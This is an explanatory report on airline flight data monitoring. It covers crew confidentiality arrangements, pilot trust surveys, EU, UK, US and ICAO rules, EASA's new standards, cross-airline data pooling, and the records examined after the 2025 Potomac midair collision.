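Without naming the crew, the safety team can raise the speed request with air traffic control, review when crews run the checklist, and use training to discuss the decision to continue. In an example from the UK CAA, an airline interviews the crew after a hard landing, revises its briefing for that airport and keeps watching landings there in case the problem recurs.

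### Who holds the key

At British Airways, the pilots' union held the key for matching coded identities to crew members. According to Holtom, pilot managers could not find out who had flown an exceedance unless the crew had also written a report. If the airline wanted to know more, a union representative who flew the same type of aircraft, usually a training captain, called the crew. The airline and the union had also agreed that the airline could not discipline crew on flight data recorder evidence alone. If the airline opened an internal investigation, the union received the data immediately.

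The word "alone" means the agreement did not rule out discipline based on other evidence, including a pilot's own account of a flight. Unless the conversation is also confidential, the promise therefore doesn't protect a pilot who talks.

In the United States, a federal rule limits what the FAA can do with the data, but it does not cover discipline by the airline itself (Lowe, Pfleiderer and Chidester, 2012, *Perceptions and Efficacy of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Programs Among Small-Scale Operators*). Protection from the employer has to come from an agreement between the airline and its pilots' union, which normally supplies the gatekeeper.

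An airline that wants the federal protection must also submit a written plan for its programme to the FAA. Jangelis (2026), in *Notice for Public Comment*, wrote for the Air Line Pilots Association that this plan helps build pilots' trust, and supported continued FAA review of both existing and new programmes.

Not every airline uses a union representative. The UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* allows any third party acceptable to both management and staff. EOFDM also describes a model in which only the safety manager has access to all the data. In the template from the aviation safety consultancy ARGUS (*FOQA Research Brief 2025*), the company's own monitoring manager contacts the pilots and may remind them of company procedures.

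A company manager can ask the crew the safety team's questions directly, whereas a union representative relays the answers second-hand. But a pilot who talks to a manager is confiding in the employer, and may take a reminder about procedures as the first step towards discipline. A union representative who knows how to interview is probably more likely to get an honest account of an error. IFALPA asks for interviewing skill and suitable qualifications, such as training in incident investigation. It also lets the union invite a crew to talk to the safety manager, if the crew is willing.

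### When the same pilot keeps appearing

A controller may have caused one fast approach, but probably not ten by the same pilot at different airports. Airlines can detect such a pattern without names by giving each pilot a fixed code. British Airways tracked the frequency and severity of exceedances for every coded pilot, and the union spoke to anyone whose record raised concern.

Once it is clear that poor practice explains the pattern, EOFDM allows the airline to identify the pilot and arrange a briefing or extra training. It adds that what looks like one pilot's weakness may come from a change in training or procedures, in which case other pilots may well share it. The UK CAA notes that an airline can fit a co-pilot into extra training fairly easily, but may struggle to do the same for a captain without anyone noticing. If the training does not work, EOFDM would have the confidential records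 passed to the head of crew training.

IFALPA and EOFDM differ on how much power the union should have. Under IFALPA's agreement, the monitoring group must be unanimous before anyone identifies a crew to the airline, which gives the union's representative a veto. EOFDM hopes for agreement, but lets managers overrule the representative if they have decided that a risk is intolerable. A union veto could leave a dangerous pilot flying, but the UK CAA reports that airlines very rarely need to lift confidentiality, because crews usually file a report when their representative advises it. If a crew does not, the airline has to weigh the chance of a recurrence against the chance that its other pilots may become less open.

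Agreements also make an exception for gross negligence, which the UK CAA describes as failing to take the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. That is close to the ordinary legal test for negligence, so an airline that applied it literally could expose crews who made honest mistakes.

Wilful violations are even harder to define. The captain on the evening approach knew the aircraft was fast, and the airline's rule required a go-around. But the cockpit audits described earlier found intentional departures from procedure on about half of flights, so an airline that withdrew protection for every one would soon be protecting very few of its pilots. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance how to distinguish ordinary shortcuts from recklessness.

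### Recovering the cause

A flight recorder stores pilots' control inputs, but Nichanian and colleagues note that the decisions behind those inputs are difficult to infer. They cite a study of arrivals at Paris Charles de Gaulle during the pandemic, when the proportion of atypical approaches rose by 50% although traffic had fallen by 90%. Controllers had been offering crews shorter routes to the runway, which leave less time to lose height and speed. An analyst with only the flight data would have seen crews arriving high and fast, which can also happen when crews plan a descent badly.

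Crew accounts may lean towards outside causes, as written reports do. A pilot who blames the controller may be right, but the safety team should check the claim against radio recordings where it can.

Yan (2014), in *Identifying Opportunities of Tracking Major Human Factors Risks through Flight Data Monitoring*, looked for ways to find human causes in the flight data themselves. Yan classified 267 reports on North American accidents and incidents from 2006 to 2010 and interviewed airline staff about the risks they saw. The main risks included crews not following standard procedures, fatigue, distraction, poor communication and high workload.

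Yan then proposed two ways for airlines to start tracking these risks. An airline could write rules to detect human-factors events, such as pilots becoming confused about what the automation is doing, or run a special study of one problem, such as pressure to be on time. A rule for confusion might flag several quick changes of autopilot mode. But a crew may also change modes quickly because a controller has changed the clearance, so the rule would identify flights to ask about without establishing the cause. For high workload, Yan adapted a NASA questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task was, so somebody would still have to ask the pilots.

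Neither study tested how often a confidential conversation finds the right cause. An airline could test this by taking events that crews blamed on a controller's instruction and comparing the gatekeeper's records with the radio recordings.

### Whether pilots trust the arrangement

*Establishing the Reliability and Validity of the Perceptions of Flight Operations Quality Assurance (PFOQA) Questionnaire* (Pfleiderer and Chidester, 2011) reports how 199 pilots at an unnamed airline answered an online questionnaire from the FAA's research institute in early 2010. Lowe and colleagues put the same questions to pilots at an FAA office that runs its own small fleet and had monitored its flights since 2006. Of about 180 pilots there, 83 replied.

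| Pilots who... | Airline | FAA office |
|---|---|---|
| worried that the airline or office would use the data for discipline | 77% | 46% |
| worried about enforcement action | 71% | 45% |
| did not trust management not to misuse the data | 74% | 36% |
| worried about release under the Freedom of Information Act | 79% | 54% |
| thought the programme had harmed morale, or would | 19% | 28% |

Of the airline's pilots who had an opinion, 93% expected monitoring to make their flying safer. But a quarter disagreed that only gatekeepers could see who had flown an exceedance. In written comments, some feared that the airline would focus on limits and miss causes, or would no longer tolerate any exceedance.

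The FAA office's results suggest that written protection does not remove pilots' fear. Its pilots had extremely strong protection against discipline, according to Lowe and colleagues, yet nearly half still worried about being disciplined. The researchers think pilots may trust the current gatekeeper but not the next one. More than half also worried about disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, although a federal regulation already addressed that risk.

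The respondents were volunteers, and nothing stopped anyone from answering twice. The pilots at the FAA office were also answering researchers from their own agency, which may have softened their criticism. Distrust plausibly makes pilots' accounts less honest, but this is unproven because neither survey asked whether they would speak frankly to a gatekeeper.

### How the conversation can go wrong

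Everyone in the conversation knows how the flight ended. After an accident, this hindsight makes a crew's mistakes look more obvious than they were at the time. Routine monitoring often has the opposite problem, because nearly all the flights it flags landed safely, and a good outcome can make a poor decision look reasonable. The evening captain can point out that the aircraft stopped with plenty of runway left. The UK CAA warns against this reasoning. In its example, a crew landed long after a hurried approach and avoided an overrun only because that runway had good braking.

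A replay can also change what pilots remember. Psychologists have shown since the 1970s that people absorb information they receive after an event into their memory of it. An animation of the evening approach would show 162 knots at 1,000 feet, and a first officer who had been reading a checklist at that moment might later remember seeing that speed. Neither IFALPA nor EOFDM specifies whether pilots should give their account before watching the replay, but that order would be safer.

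The replay is sometimes wrong, because the recorder can store a different value from the one the crew saw. On the A330 described earlier, a replay could have persuaded the pilots that they had misread the oil pressure warning.

Holtom says that pilots at airlines without monitoring often fear the data will contradict them, but that it nearly always supports them. Holtom gives no figures for this, and the data did contradict the captain in the Gibraltar case described earlier.

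At a small airline, removing the names may not keep the crew anonymous. If only two captains fly a type of aircraft, the date and the airport will identify the crew to anyone who has seen the roster. IFALPA accepts that one person at a small airline may have to do several jobs, but insists that the union's representative should never also be a manager who oversees pilots. EOFDM is less strict and lets the safety manager or a member of the monitoring team act as gatekeeper.

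Such an airline cannot keep pilots anonymous, but the few people who know a pilot's name can keep it confidential. The UK CAA prefers confidentiality to anonymity anyway, because analysts can then connect the flight data with other reports. But pilots have to trust those few people. Pfleiderer and Chidester cite a 2010 federal audit which found that only 17% of smaller US airlines had an FAA-approved monitoring programme. The auditors named pilots' fear of misuse as one of the main obstacles to voluntary safety programmes in general. For some common exceedances, the FAA office that Lowe and colleagues studied avoided the problem by sending all its pilots quarterly feedback that identified no one, but the office could not learn from this why the exceedances had happened.

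The best-documented misuse of monitoring was in air traffic control. In the 1980s, the FAA introduced software that alerted managers whenever two aircraft came too close together. Its official purpose was to reduce errors, but Lowe and colleagues, citing a 1986 magazine article, write that managers routinely used it for discipline. If managers decided a pilot was at fault, the pilot could temporarily lose their licence. Controllers and pilots called the software the "snitch patch". More than 20 years later, Lowe and colleagues thought its reputation still made it harder for pilots to trust flight data monitoring.

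Under IFALPA's agreement, either side can withdraw if someone misuses the data or breaks confidentiality. Where the law requires monitoring, the airline would still have to analyse its flights after a withdrawal, but its pilots would have little reason to explain them.

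## What the law requires and protects in different countries

Airlines in the EU and the UK have to monitor flight data from their larger aircraft, whether or not their pilots cooperate. American airlines can choose whether to do so. Pilots have some protection from punishment under both systems, but the European rules mainly limit what the airline can do to them, while the American rules mainly limit what the regulator can do.

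| | Who must run a programme | Who sees the data | What bars punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO standard | Commercial operators of aeroplanes over 27,000 kg, and of some new ones over 15,000 kg | National rules decide | Programmes must be non-punitive and protect the sources of the data |
| European Union | Commercial operators of aeroplanes over 27,000 kg, and of offshore helicopters that must carry a flight data recorder | People the airline authorises | The rule itself, and a signed procedure that protects the crew's identity |
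| United Kingdom | Commercial operators of aeroplanes over 27,000 kg | People the airline authorises | The same as in the EU |
| United States | Nobody | The airline's monitoring team; FAA inspectors see combined data without names | The FAA may not use data from an approved programme for enforcement, except for criminal or deliberate acts |

India and China are ICAO members, so the international standard applies to them except where either has notified ICAO of a difference. India's regulator makes monitoring compulsory. China's regulator also runs a central station that collects quick access recorder (QAR) data from the country's airlines, which gives it much closer access to the data than the FAA has. If a country tied pilots' pay or licences to exceedances, it would depart from ICAO's requirement that programmes be non-punitive and would have to notify ICAO of the difference.

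### ICAO's new limit for smaller airliners

For almost 20 years, ICAO required monitoring only for aeroplanes over 27,000 kg. ICAO's *Amendment 49 to Annex 6 Part I Related to FDAP* (2024) keeps that requirement and adds a second group, with effect from 28 November 2024. The new group consists of aeroplanes over 15,000 kg that have more than 19 passenger seats and receive their first certificate of airworthiness on or after 1 January 2027. (This certificate shows that an individual aircraft is fit to fly.)

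Aeroplanes in both groups "shall be equipped with a means to support a flight data analysis programme", and their operators must run one. ICAO only recommends a programme for other aeroplanes over 15,000 kg, a threshold that used to be 20,000 kg.

Most of the aircraft in the new group will be regional airliners. The ATR 72, a turboprop with about 70 seats, weighs up to about 23,000 kg, so it was below the old limit. If a regional airline that flies ten of them takes delivery of two new ones in 2027, the standard will cover only those two. This spares airlines the cost of refitting old aircraft, but an airline that buys only second-hand aircraft could avoid the requirement for many years.

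The amendment began with a 2017 study by a regional safety group for the Americas, which compared the costs and benefits of lowering the weight limit. ICAO's specialists took up the proposal, and ICAO consulted its member states in August 2021. About a quarter of them (46) replied. The ICAO Council adopted the amendment in March 2024, and the first aircraft it covers will enter service in 2027, ten years after the study.

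ICAO says it chose the new limit after extensive analysis of accident data. In its impact assessment, it predicts a safety benefit and higher costs for operators that have to start a programme, but doesn't quantify either. It expects these operators to need two to five years to get ready. An operator that took five years from the amendment's adoption would be ready in 2029, two years after the first affected aircraft arrived.

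A state can also opt out by notifying ICAO of a difference between its own rules and the standard, as the United States must if it keeps its programmes voluntary. ICAO admits that states do not always notify differences promptly or keep them up to date, so its records do not reliably show which countries follow the standard.

### Why EASA tightened its standards

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/1329* (2015) requires airlines to have a flight data monitoring programme for aeroplanes over 27,000 kg, as part of their management system. The programme must be non-punitive and protect the sources of the data. The UK CAA's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring-aeroplanes* uses the same wording for these requirements.

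EASA sets out the detail in its "acceptable means of compliance", which are standards that an airline can follow to show that it meets the law. An airline may instead propose another method to its national authority. Guidance material ranks below these standards and explains the rules. An inspector cannot fault an airline merely for ignoring guidance.

Airlines could meet the old standards with very little effort. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2024-02* (2024) describes what inspectors found at several operators. One could not say what share of its flights it monitored. Another used standard rules not adapted to its own procedures, so the results were not relevant. A third had no rules covering some phases of flight. A fourth had set its limits so wide that exceedances were too rare to show a trend.

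Inspectors often could not record a formal finding against such operators, because the standards set no minimum performance. EASA does not publish the inspection reports or say how many operators had each fault, so these examples do not show how common the problem is. The survey of 46 operators described earlier was more reassuring, since none reported a capture rate below 60%, but an operator that had never calculated its rate could not have answered accurately.

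EASA had tried persuasion first. It had promoted good practice through EOFDM since 2011, and the forum had published several hundred pages of free technical guidance. By 2024 EASA had concluded that advice alone would not be enough, and it proposed minimum standards for recovering, processing and keeping data. After consulting the industry, it relaxed several of them:

| | Proposed in 2024 | Adopted in 2025 |
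|---|---|---|
| Capture rate | 80% for each aeroplane, or 60% if the cost would be disproportionate | 80% across the fleet, or 60% for fleets of fewer than 20; aeroplanes with fewer than 50 flights a year do not count |
| Noticing that an aeroplane has stopped supplying data | 15 days, or 22 if the cost would be disproportionate | 22 days or ten flights, then 120 days to fix the fault |
| Processing 80% of the flights collected | 15 days, or 22 if the cost would be disproportionate | 22 days or ten flights |
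| Keeping the data | 80% for two years | 80% for two years, except after a change of software or supplier |

Airlines had objected that spare parts for recording equipment can take a long time to arrive, so they would have had to keep moving parts around the fleet to reach 80% on every aeroplane.

A fleet-wide rate solves that problem, but it can hide a long gap on one aircraft. Suppose an airline has 30 aeroplanes that each make six flights a day, and the recorder on one of them fails. The airline may take 22 days to notice and another 120 to repair it. By then the aeroplane has made about 850 flights that nobody can analyse, but the fleet's annual capture rate has fallen by only 1.3 percentage points.

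One respondent thought that keeping data for two years would waste storage, while another wanted it kept for five. EASA considered two years enough to follow long-term trends, account for seasonal differences and test new rules on old flights.

Under the new standards, a programme should also cover four risks: running off a runway, colliding in mid-air, losing control and flying into terrain. This condition applies only to aeroplanes that received their first certificate of airworthiness in 2016 or later, so an airline with an older fleet can still leave out one of the four. Limits should be tight enough to detect departures from normal practice before they become serious enough to report, which deals with the operator whose limits were too wide.

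One respondent wanted airlines to set targets for their exceedance rates as well. EASA refused, partly because the rate depends on how an airline defines the event. The refusal was sensible, since an airline with a target could meet it by loosening the limit.

EASA's *ED Decision 2025/020/R*, dated 2 December 2025, introduces the new standards for aeroplanes and offshore helicopters from 1 January 2028. Although the reform is meant to make airlines check their own performance, the agency plans no evaluation of whether the standards work, apart from its usual inspections and contact with the industry.

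### Where the new standards leave pilots and British airlines

From 2028, an airline's internal auditors will have to check its monitoring procedures, including those that protect the crew's identity. EASA lets one person manage both safety and compliance, but whoever audits the programme cannot also be responsible for it. A very small airline may therefore have to bring in an outside auditor.

One operator pointed out that it is hard to hide a crew's identity at a small company. EASA replied that even a small airline should give access to the data only to people it has specifically authorised.

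Airlines also use flight data to save fuel and plan maintenance. Pilots who trust the safety office with their data may be less comfortable with a fuel manager seeing which pilots burn the most fuel. EASA recommends protecting the crew's identity in the same way whatever the purpose, but only in guidance, so an inspector could not fault an airline just for ignoring the recommendation.

British airlines do not have to follow EASA's changes, because the UK has left the EU. Under the UK CAA's standard, an airline should keep its full data until it has finished reviewing and acting on them, and then keep a reduced set for long-term trends. An airline that kept only this minimum might no longer have the full flight data it needed to investigate a new problem. For example, the analysts who discovered pilots using the tiller at high speed had to search two months of past landings.

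The EU's weight limit was still 27,000 kg in December 2025. EASA had said in 2024 that adopting ICAO's lower limit was outside the scope of the proposal. If the EU limit does not change, EU states will have to notify ICAO of the difference.

### What the American promise covers

An American airline that wants legal protection for its data can ask the FAA to approve its monitoring programme under the regulation 14 CFR 13.401. *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*, a 2026 FAA filing to the White House budget office, lists 57 operators with a programme and four awaiting approval, compared with 14 approved programmes in 2004. The FAA expects 69 within three years.

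An airline with an approved programme must invite its FAA inspectors to review trends at least every three months. The inspectors see combined data without names and use it to check that the airline has corrected any problem. They could learn that unstable approaches had doubled at one airport, but not who had flown them.

The FAA may not use data from an approved programme in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. "Deliberate" is as hard to define here as "wilful violation" is in a union agreement. Read literally, it could cover the evening captain's decision to continue.

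The protection covers the data, not the event, so if the FAA learned of the same approach from a controller, it could investigate on that evidence. It can also withdraw its approval from an airline that fails to take corrective action the data show is necessary for safety.

A separate law, which Congress passed in 1996, forbids the FAA to publicly release safety information that an airline has provided voluntarily, if the agency finds that disclosure would discourage airlines from providing information it needs for its safety work and that withholding the information is consistent with its safety duties. An FAA order applies this protection to FOQA data.

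That law binds the FAA and any agency that receives the information from it. It does not stop a court in a civil case from ordering an airline to hand over its own copy, so one of the fears that delayed flight data monitoring in the United States in the 1990s still has some basis.

The paperwork takes little time. The FAA estimates that an airline spends about 100 hours writing its plan and 30 hours a year preparing summaries for inspectors. These estimates exclude the recorders, software and analysts, which surely cost much more than the paperwork.

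### When an exceedance has to become a report

Under the EU's reporting law, Regulation 376/2014, a pilot has 72 hours to report an event after becoming aware of it. The airline then has up to 72 hours to tell the national authority. An automatic trigger from flight data monitoring software does not count as an occurrence, because a person may not have looked at it yet. But once a person learns of a reportable event from the software, the 72 hours begin.

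Suppose a crew makes a hard landing but believes it was only firm, so it files no report. The airline processes the flight's data on day 22, the latest day that EASA's new standard normally allows if the airline has chosen the 22-day limit. An analyst confirms the hard landing on day 29. The airline can then wait until day 32 to tell the authority without missing any deadline. Meanwhile, the aircraft may have kept flying without the inspection that a hard landing calls for.

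This arrangement gives an airline a small incentive to read its flight data slowly, because it cannot miss a reporting deadline for data that nobody has read. EASA's limits on processing times reduce this incentive. Some delay for validation is still reasonable, because an analyst who reported every raw trigger within 72 hours would send the authority many false alarms.

The new standards also directly connect flight data monitoring with occurrence reporting. An airline should be able to show which kinds of reportable event its monitoring rules can detect. If the rules detect an event that the crew hasn't reported, the airline can ask the crew for a late report, as the gatekeeper did after the evening approach.

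Regulation 376/2014 also requires a just culture, a policy of not punishing honest errors while not tolerating gross negligence or wilful violations. An employer may not penalise staff for reporting an event or for being mentioned in someone else's report. Staff lose this protection for wilful misconduct, or for disregarding an obvious risk so seriously that it amounts to a profound failure of professional responsibility. Such a failure is much more serious than a simple lack of reasonable care, which is how the UK CAA describes gross negligence in its advice on monitoring agreements.

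The same hard landing can therefore come under two sets of protections, one for the flight data and one for the report. EASA found that many operators were unsure which principles to follow when they combined flight data with reports. It worried that an airline could discourage crews from reporting by mishandling the flight data. From 2028, an airline's conditions for revealing a crew's identity should be consistent with the reporting law.

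One respondent proposed that, if pilots' representatives would not agree to a procedure for protecting identities, managers should be able to adopt one alone, using the exceptions in the reporting law. EASA rejected this because the existing requirement for agreement had applied for more than ten years and, it said, caused very few reported difficulties.

### Whether to make monitoring compulsory

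The best argument for a mandate is that the airlines with the weakest safety management may be the least likely to volunteer. American figures give this some support, since only 17% of smaller US airlines had an approved programme in 2010, according to the federal audit mentioned earlier. The 57 programmes in 2026 are a large increase, but the FAA's filing does not give the number of operators that could have one, so the share still unmonitored is unclear.

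The filing also says that operators responsible for 99% of operations in US airspace share safety data with a national programme. Those data include crew reports and other safety information as well as flight data, so the figure is not the share of flights that airlines monitor. It suggests that large airlines will take part in safety programmes even when the law doesn't require it, and that the main reason for a mandate is to cover small airlines.

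A regulator can watch flights from the ground without using an airline's data, because aircraft broadcast their position throughout a flight and companies sell the recorded signals. But EASA points out that these broadcasts contain only a small part of what an airline collects, too little for most monitoring rules.

Europe's experience is the best evidence against relying on a mandate to make monitoring useful. EU law has required monitoring since 2008. In 2021, an EASA review found that the resources of many small and medium-sized operators "do not allow them to achieve something more than mere compliance with the rules". These operators had few staff and limited technical knowledge, used ready-made rules, and paid someone else to process their data.

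Minimum standards may improve this, since inspectors can now check a capture rate or ask to see two years of data. They also cost small airlines more relative to their size, though EASA expects the extra cost to be slight. One respondent called the cost assessment partly unrealistic, and EASA replied that the criticism was not substantiated. EASA judged the expected safety benefit to be medium, without measuring it. It says that conventional risk assessment does not suit monitoring, because analysing a flight afterwards cannot make that flight any safer.

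EASA did not apply the new standards to airlines that monitor smaller aircraft voluntarily. Some respondents wanted it to, but the agency feared that stricter conditions would deter other airlines from starting to do so. The same concern applies in the United States, where every programme is voluntary and the FAA could lose some if it asked for too much.

The 1996 US statute protects only information that airlines provide voluntarily. If the United States made flight data monitoring mandatory, Congress would have to extend the statute to keep the data confidential.

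Customers can also press operators to monitor their flights. The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers required offshore helicopter operators to do so several years before EU law did in 2019, and an oil company can refuse to hire an operator that does not comply. Airline passengers have no such power, since they cannot easily find out how well an airline monitors its flights. Despite this customer pressure, EASA included offshore operators in its criticism of ineffective programmes.

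Some of what makes a programme useful is hard to require by law. EASA wanted airlines to have analysts who understood their data and rules, but the industry has no agreed standard or syllabus for training them, so inspectors would have had nothing to measure their knowledge against. EASA settled for requiring access to documents instead. For aircraft that enter service from late 2028, an airline will have to be able to show, within 90 days of starting to fly one, where each recorded value comes from and how each rule works. The software may generate these documents automatically, so an airline could produce them without employing anyone who understands them.

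## Pooling data across airlines and acting on it

Many airlines pool their flight data and crew reports, often with their regulator, because each airline sees only its own flights. Suppose a dangerous event happens once in 500,000 flights. An airline that makes 100,000 flights a year will see it about once every five years, far too rarely for the trend analysis described earlier. A group of airlines that together make 10 million flights a year will see it about 20 times a year. Pooling also helps when the cause is an airport's layout or an air traffic control procedure, which the airline needs somebody else to fix.

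### What goes in and what comes back

The main American pool is Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the FAA and the industry founded in October 2007. It began with seven airlines, according to ASIAS's *About*. By 2024 it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

Airlines can send flight data to ASIAS every month, along with their employees' voluntary reports. MITRE removes identifying details, combines the data and analyses them for the FAA. MITRE also has radar tracks, weather records and controllers' reports.

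Removing those details too early makes the data less useful, because an analyst can't match a recording to a radar track without knowing which flight it came from. In 2015, the members agreed to let analysts join different records of the same flight. ASIAS says this made possible a 2021 study of abnormalities in the radio beams that guide aircraft to the runway. After the study, the FAA warned pilots about the abnormalities.

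Members get back dashboards, studies and benchmarks, which let an airline compare its own rates with the combined rates of the others. They can ask for combined figures, but ASIAS does not evaluate individual events. According to the FAA, an airline must approve any of its information before it goes into an industry-wide exchange. These limits encourage airlines to contribute, but outsiders see very little. Even the NTSB needs an agreement with ASIAS's board to get combined figures from the FAA's software for tracking how close aircraft come to each other.

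Europe's Data4Safety works in a similar way. *Introduction to Data4Safety (D4S)* (Kinders, 2025) lists its members in March 2025, which included 14 airlines, 24 national authorities, eight air traffic control organisations and eight airports. The airlines had about 1,935 aircraft, or 29% of the commercial fleet in EASA's member states. A contractor chosen by EASA holds the data, and a panel of members supervises it, according to EASA's *2024* (2024). The programme's rules forbid using the data to single out an airline or a person for inspection. One of its first studies examined poor take-off performance, the kind of problem French investigators had raised after the Bogotá incident.

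Removing an airline's name from data about an airport does not hide the airline if no other member flies there. Data4Safety therefore applies a "rule of three", which in data pools usually means showing a result only if at least three members contributed to it. An airport that only two members serve would then be left out of the results, even if its approach is dangerous. As more airlines join, results can be shown for more airports.

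The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs a worldwide pool of flight data called the Flight Data eXchange. In December 2023 it held data from 15 million flights by 7,500 aircraft, according to IATA (2023). IATA's wider data programme included 198 airlines, but it also collects incident reports, so some of those airlines may not have been sending flight data. IATA has no authority over airports or air traffic controllers, so it can only try to persuade them to change.

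### How Denver got a new approach

ASIAS passes many of its findings to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), an American group in which government and industry agree on safety measures. The first ASIAS study, in 2008, was on ground proximity warnings and led to three safety measures. In 2014, CAST adopted measures based entirely on ASIAS data for the first time, without waiting for an accident or incident. Those measures dealt with aircraft that strayed from their departure routes.

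The best-documented case is a problem with collision alerts at Denver. An airliner's collision avoidance system gives a warning, called a traffic advisory, before it commands the crew to climb or descend.

After Denver finished a runway project in 2004, crews approaching parallel runways 16L and 16R began to get a lot of these alerts. FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Alerts at Denver* (2022) explains that the system's designers had not allowed for aircraft flying side by side towards an airport at such a high elevation. The alerts were often unnecessary, but obeying them caused unstable approaches and go-arounds.

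CAST recommended changing the procedure in 2010. In June 2019, controllers began keeping the two streams of traffic 1,000 feet apart vertically, in case an aircraft overshot its turn onto final approach. Crews then got fewer commands while the aircraft were converging but more once on final approach, and the overall rate stayed about the same.

By 2022 many crews had stopped relying on the system. On about 17% of approaches, while the aircraft were still converging, crews had switched it to a setting that gives warnings but no commands. About 20% of aircraft switched to this setting after receiving a command. Crews using this setting would get no command if there were a real risk of collision.

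ASIAS's analysis for a joint FAA and industry team then led to an approach to runway 16R that is offset laterally by 3 degrees. It took effect on 30 November 2023, according to the FAA's *Planned Implementation of 3° Lateral Offset Approaches Serving Runway 16R at Denver*. The FAA predicted from its studies that the change would prevent the unwanted commands, but ASIAS's history gives no alert rate since then. Monitoring was useful here because it showed that the first fix had not worked, though the second fix came 13 years after CAST's recommendation.

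### What the records showed near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The jet was approaching runway 33, and the helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank that passes under that approach. A helicopter over the shoreline at the route's 200-foot limit would be about 75 feet below a jet on the normal path to the runway, and closer if it flew further out over the water.

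After the crash, the NTSB collected the existing records of close encounters in the area:

| Record | Period | What it contained | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar tracks near two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet, 348 of them within 500 feet | The FAA's air traffic branch |
| Radar tracks of airliners and helicopters | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 encounters within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically, 85 of them within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically | The FAA's air traffic branch and ASIAS |
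| Encounters of all kinds that FAA software flagged as risky | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 | The FAA's air traffic branch and ASIAS |
| Alerts about helicopters in airlines' flight data | 2021 to 2024 | 5,328 traffic advisories and 78 commands | Each airline for its own flights, and ASIAS |
| Commands that ground stations picked up | April 2023 to March 2025 | 366, with 56 helicopters identified | The FAA and buyers of the data |
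| Pilots' voluntary reports to airlines | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 close calls with helicopters | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 close calls with helicopters | The FAA's air traffic branch and ASIAS |
| Reports to NASA's ASRS | 1988 to 2024 | 33 close calls with helicopters | Anyone |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | None near the airport | The Army |

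These counts overlap, so they can't be added together. Not all of the 15,214 encounters were near-collisions. Controllers at Washington often let a pilot who could see another aircraft pass closer to it than usual, and radar does not show when they did. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that successive estimates conflicted and that there was no standard definition of a close encounter. Still, the count of 348 encounters within 500 feet should have worried anyone who saw it.

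Comparing the airport with others would have been falsely reassuring. Airliners near it received 13.9 commands per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, and it ranked 114th out of 257 airports. One likely reason is that the system suppresses commands when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet, and jets cross the helicopter route below that height. The crew of the PSA jet got a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but no command.

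ASIAS had noticed some risk from commands near bridges farther from the airport, where aircraft flew higher. Traffic advisories still work at lower heights, but about half of the airliners using the airport were not set up to record them for monitoring.

### Why the helicopter route stayed where it was

The Army did not detect the problem. Defence Department policy required it to monitor flight data, but an Army official testified that the department had declined to fund the programme. Radar data later showed that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened had gone above the altitude limit at least once. The NTSB thinks the Army would probably have noticed this if it had been analysing its own flights. The brigade's pilots had also filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident.

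Other helicopter operators were largely unaware that they were setting off alerts in airliners. A helicopter without a collision avoidance system gets no alert of its own, and the FAA had no established process for telling the helicopter's operator. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

The FAA's air traffic branch had plenty of data but did not analyse them for this risk. It used one set of radar data mainly to study efficiency, not to track close encounters or helicopters flying above their altitude limits. Its other system was designed to flag risky encounters, but the staff who reviewed them focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of the 874 as a near midair collision. In 2022, the FAA introduced a way to look for patterns across such encounters, then withdrew it after three months to revise it. It still had no date for using the revised version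 nationwide when the NTSB published its report.

Nobody outside the FAA had all the evidence. PSA took part in ASIAS and reviewed its data every month, but the data were three to six months old and the airline could not see the radar-based measurements. The Army did not belong to ASIAS and did not ask the FAA for data. ASIAS had access to the radar measurements but was not actively monitoring them.

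The airport's controllers understood the danger without any of this. In 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in about the same place. Controllers formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4 and raised the idea again in later years. Members recalled that senior managers gave them no explanation of why the FAA did not adopt it. The FAA also refused to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, because it used that term only for places on the ground. Its own rules required an annual review of the chart, but it could not produce a record of any review.

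The controllers' lack of authority was probably the most damaging failure, because they had found the hazard and proposed a remedy more than a decade before the crash. The FAA removed that section of the route from its charts about six weeks afterward. Better analysis might have strengthened the controllers' case, since managers would have found a count of 348 close encounters harder to dismiss than a few people's concerns. But nobody can be sure it would have changed the decision, because the FAA never gave its reasons.

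Investigators also had the advantage of knowing where to look. Before the crash, an analyst would have had to pick out this airport from hundreds, using measures on which it did not always look unusual. Still, the FAA has since used similar data to search for conflicts around helicopter routes nationwide, so such a search was feasible.

### What auditors asked for and what the FAA did

The US transport department's inspector general had already audited ASIAS twice. In *FAA’s Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*, Guzzetti (2013) reported that the system still had few advanced capabilities and that FAA inspectors had limited access to it. DOT OIG (2021) found that ASIAS had grown to 41 airlines but had no robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis. Inspectors still could not see national trends that might have improved their oversight. The FAA did not expect to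 add full predictive capabilities until 2025.

The FAA agreed to all three of the 2021 recommendations, which were about setting priorities, giving inspectors better data and explaining how to use the non-confidential part of ASIAS. The ASIAS programme says it began developing and introducing a modernised system in 2025. These changes could improve analysis, but they would not oblige anyone to act on the results.

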